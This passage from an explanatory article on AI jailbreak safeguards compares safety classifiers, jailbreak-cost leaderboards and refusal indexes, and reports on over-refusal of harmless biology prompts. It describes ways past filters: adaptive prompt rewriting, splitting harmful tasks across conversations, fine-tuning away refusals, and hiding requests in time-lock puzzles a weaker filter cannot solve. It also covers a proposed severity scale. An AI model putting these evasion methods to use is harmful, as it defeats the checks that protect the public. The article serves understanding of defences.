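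| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard is designed to detect manipulated prompts, not harmful topics, so it was perhaps the wrong tool for this test. The study's main finding holds without it, since o3 caught nearly everything that PromptGuard did. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost almost a cent per sample, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. The harmless requests were also hard to tell from harmful ones, such as a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, so all the filters would flag a smaller share of everyday traffic.

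These attacks were designed without the filters in mind. In one small experiment, Xin and colleagues adapted the self-rewriting attack to the filter by making it continue until the answer was harmful and passed OpenAI's moderation service. The standard attack succeeded in 97.6% of cases without a filter and 28.4% with one. The adapted attack succeeded in 88.3%, and needed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0.

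Xin and colleagues conclude that filters make attacks meaningfully harder. In this experiment, the moderation service added fewer than two rounds of automatic rewriting, which would deter hardly anyone. But it was one of the weaker filters in the study, and the experiment doesn't show how well the same approach would work against Llama Guard or o3, let alone against a classifier that bans persistent users.

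### Comparing the safeguards of different companies

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks down into their components and built a tool that recombines them automatically. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a universal jailbreak cost less than $300 to find for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested. The tool found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

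The estimates apply to an unskilled attacker who relies on the tool. For some models, an expert who built on the successful attacks found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and calls the result a floor rather than a certificate of safety. The ranking is more informative than the dollar amounts because all four models faced the same attacks. The ranking also shows the limits of one company's efforts, since an attacker whom Fable refuses can try Grok.

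Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on requests for help with chemical weapons. A small difference per attempt can become a large one when an attacker keeps trying. If attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds would be 69% for Gemini 4 Neon and 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

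A refusal can come from the protected model or the service around it, and tests of commercial products often mix the two. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that reports on both. The index combines four public tests with a new one that disguises harmful requests using common jailbreak techniques. Its score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

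Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, so any classifiers there count towards the score. It runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers without classifiers. This unequal treatment is fair for the purpose of reproducing what a motivated attacker would face. However, a closed model's higher score may be due to a classifier rather than better refusal training. To separate the two effects, the index distinguishes refusals returned by the API from refusals written by the model.

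A guarded system's refusals can differ greatly from those of the model alone. *RefusalBench* sent the same biological research prompts to 19 models in May 2026, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy code. *RefusalBench* concludes that these refusals came mainly from the way customers access the models, not from the models' weights. A biologist would have learned little from them about what Claude itself had been trained to decline.

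The Safety Index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It omits subjects on which the right answer depends on context, which include many of the hardest cases. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a service treats a penetration tester or a virologist.

Scores can also go out of date without a new model release, because a company can change its classifiers at any time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models on 542 biology prompts that experts wrote and sorted by risk. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most models' scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

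### Missing classifiers and divided requests

These results all assume that the attacker has to go through the guarded service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier that its developer recommends. The model's trained refusals remain, but Qi and colleagues showed with Llama 2 that a little fine-tuning removes most of them. A developer who releases weights therefore has to judge the model by what it can do with its safeguards removed.

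Classifiers also judge one exchange or conversation at a time, so an attacker can get past them by splitting a harmful task into parts that look harmless. A customer of the bookshop might ask who was in the library at nine o'clock, who owned the knife and who inherited the house. Each answer obeys a rule against naming the murderer, but together they identify him or her. Forbidding all such questions would prevent anyone from discussing the plot.

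A harmful task divided into parts is harder to detect when the parts arrive in separate conversations, from separate accounts or at different companies. Stored records help a company find patterns across its own traffic, which was one reason for Anthropic's 30-day rule, but no company can read its competitors' logs. The attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine the answers, so this method is a greater danger with experts than with the novices whom Constitutional Classifiers were mainly designed to stop.

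### A proof about filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that some attacks will defeat any filter that has less computing time than the model it protects. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which encrypts a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation that extra processors can't speed up.

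The attacker seals a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not, then hides the sealed message in the wording of an ordinary prompt. The model solves the puzzle and answers the request. Without solving the puzzle, no efficient method can tell the prompt from a harmless one, so the filter can't detect the request. More training data would not help, because the filter would still lack the computation to solve the puzzle.

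The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is faster than the model. Most safety classifiers are, since a filter as large as the protected model would roughly double the cost of the service. Finally, it assumes that the model can recover the hidden message and will act on it. The theorem shows that such models can exist, but it does not show that Claude or GPT is one of them.

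A filter on answers might still catch the harm if the model replies in plain language. In a second result, however, Ball and colleagues describe a setting in which filtering answers is also computationally intractable. The result doesn't cover every setting, so checks on answers may still be useful in others.

They conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety, and that judgement has to be part of the model itself. The theorem leaves open whether a monitor that reads the model's activations would work. The model has to decode the request before it can answer, so its activations may contain some trace of the decoded request. The theorem also doesn't show how often real attackers could use the weakness. It rules out only a perfect classifier, so one that stops 99% of attempts is still possible. The codes and ciphers that people used against Anthropic's classifiers exploit a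 similar gap between what the model and the filter can decode, but far less reliably.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

If some jailbreaks will always get through, companies and governments need a way to tell serious ones from trivial ones. The dispute over Amazon's report on Fable 5 arose partly because they had no common measure of severity. Anthropic has since proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

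Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

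The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it if the formula understates the danger, for example because no fix is in sight, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the rating stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was made public in December 2021. In this hypothetical example, a jailbreak leads a model to find the flaw just before then, when no other tool can. The jailbreak scores high for capability gain because the model has done the work of a top expert. It scores zero for breadth if it finds only this flaw, high for ease if it works as soon as a beginner pastes it in, and zero for discoverability if only a trusted researcher knows it. The sum might suggest a middling level, but reviewers could raise it because a new critical flaw in software that runs almost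 everywhere calls for a response, however narrow the technique.

The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, even if the model behaved identically. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the model adds nothing to what an attacker can already do. The capability gain is therefore zero, and the other three scores no longer count.

This rule makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to one jailbreak. But when a competitor releases a strong model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model become less severe on the scale, even though the world has become more dangerous. The rule also suits Anthropic, because Amazon's technique, as Anthropic itself describes it, would rate at or near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic has asked for criticism of the draft and now runs a programme for outside researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.
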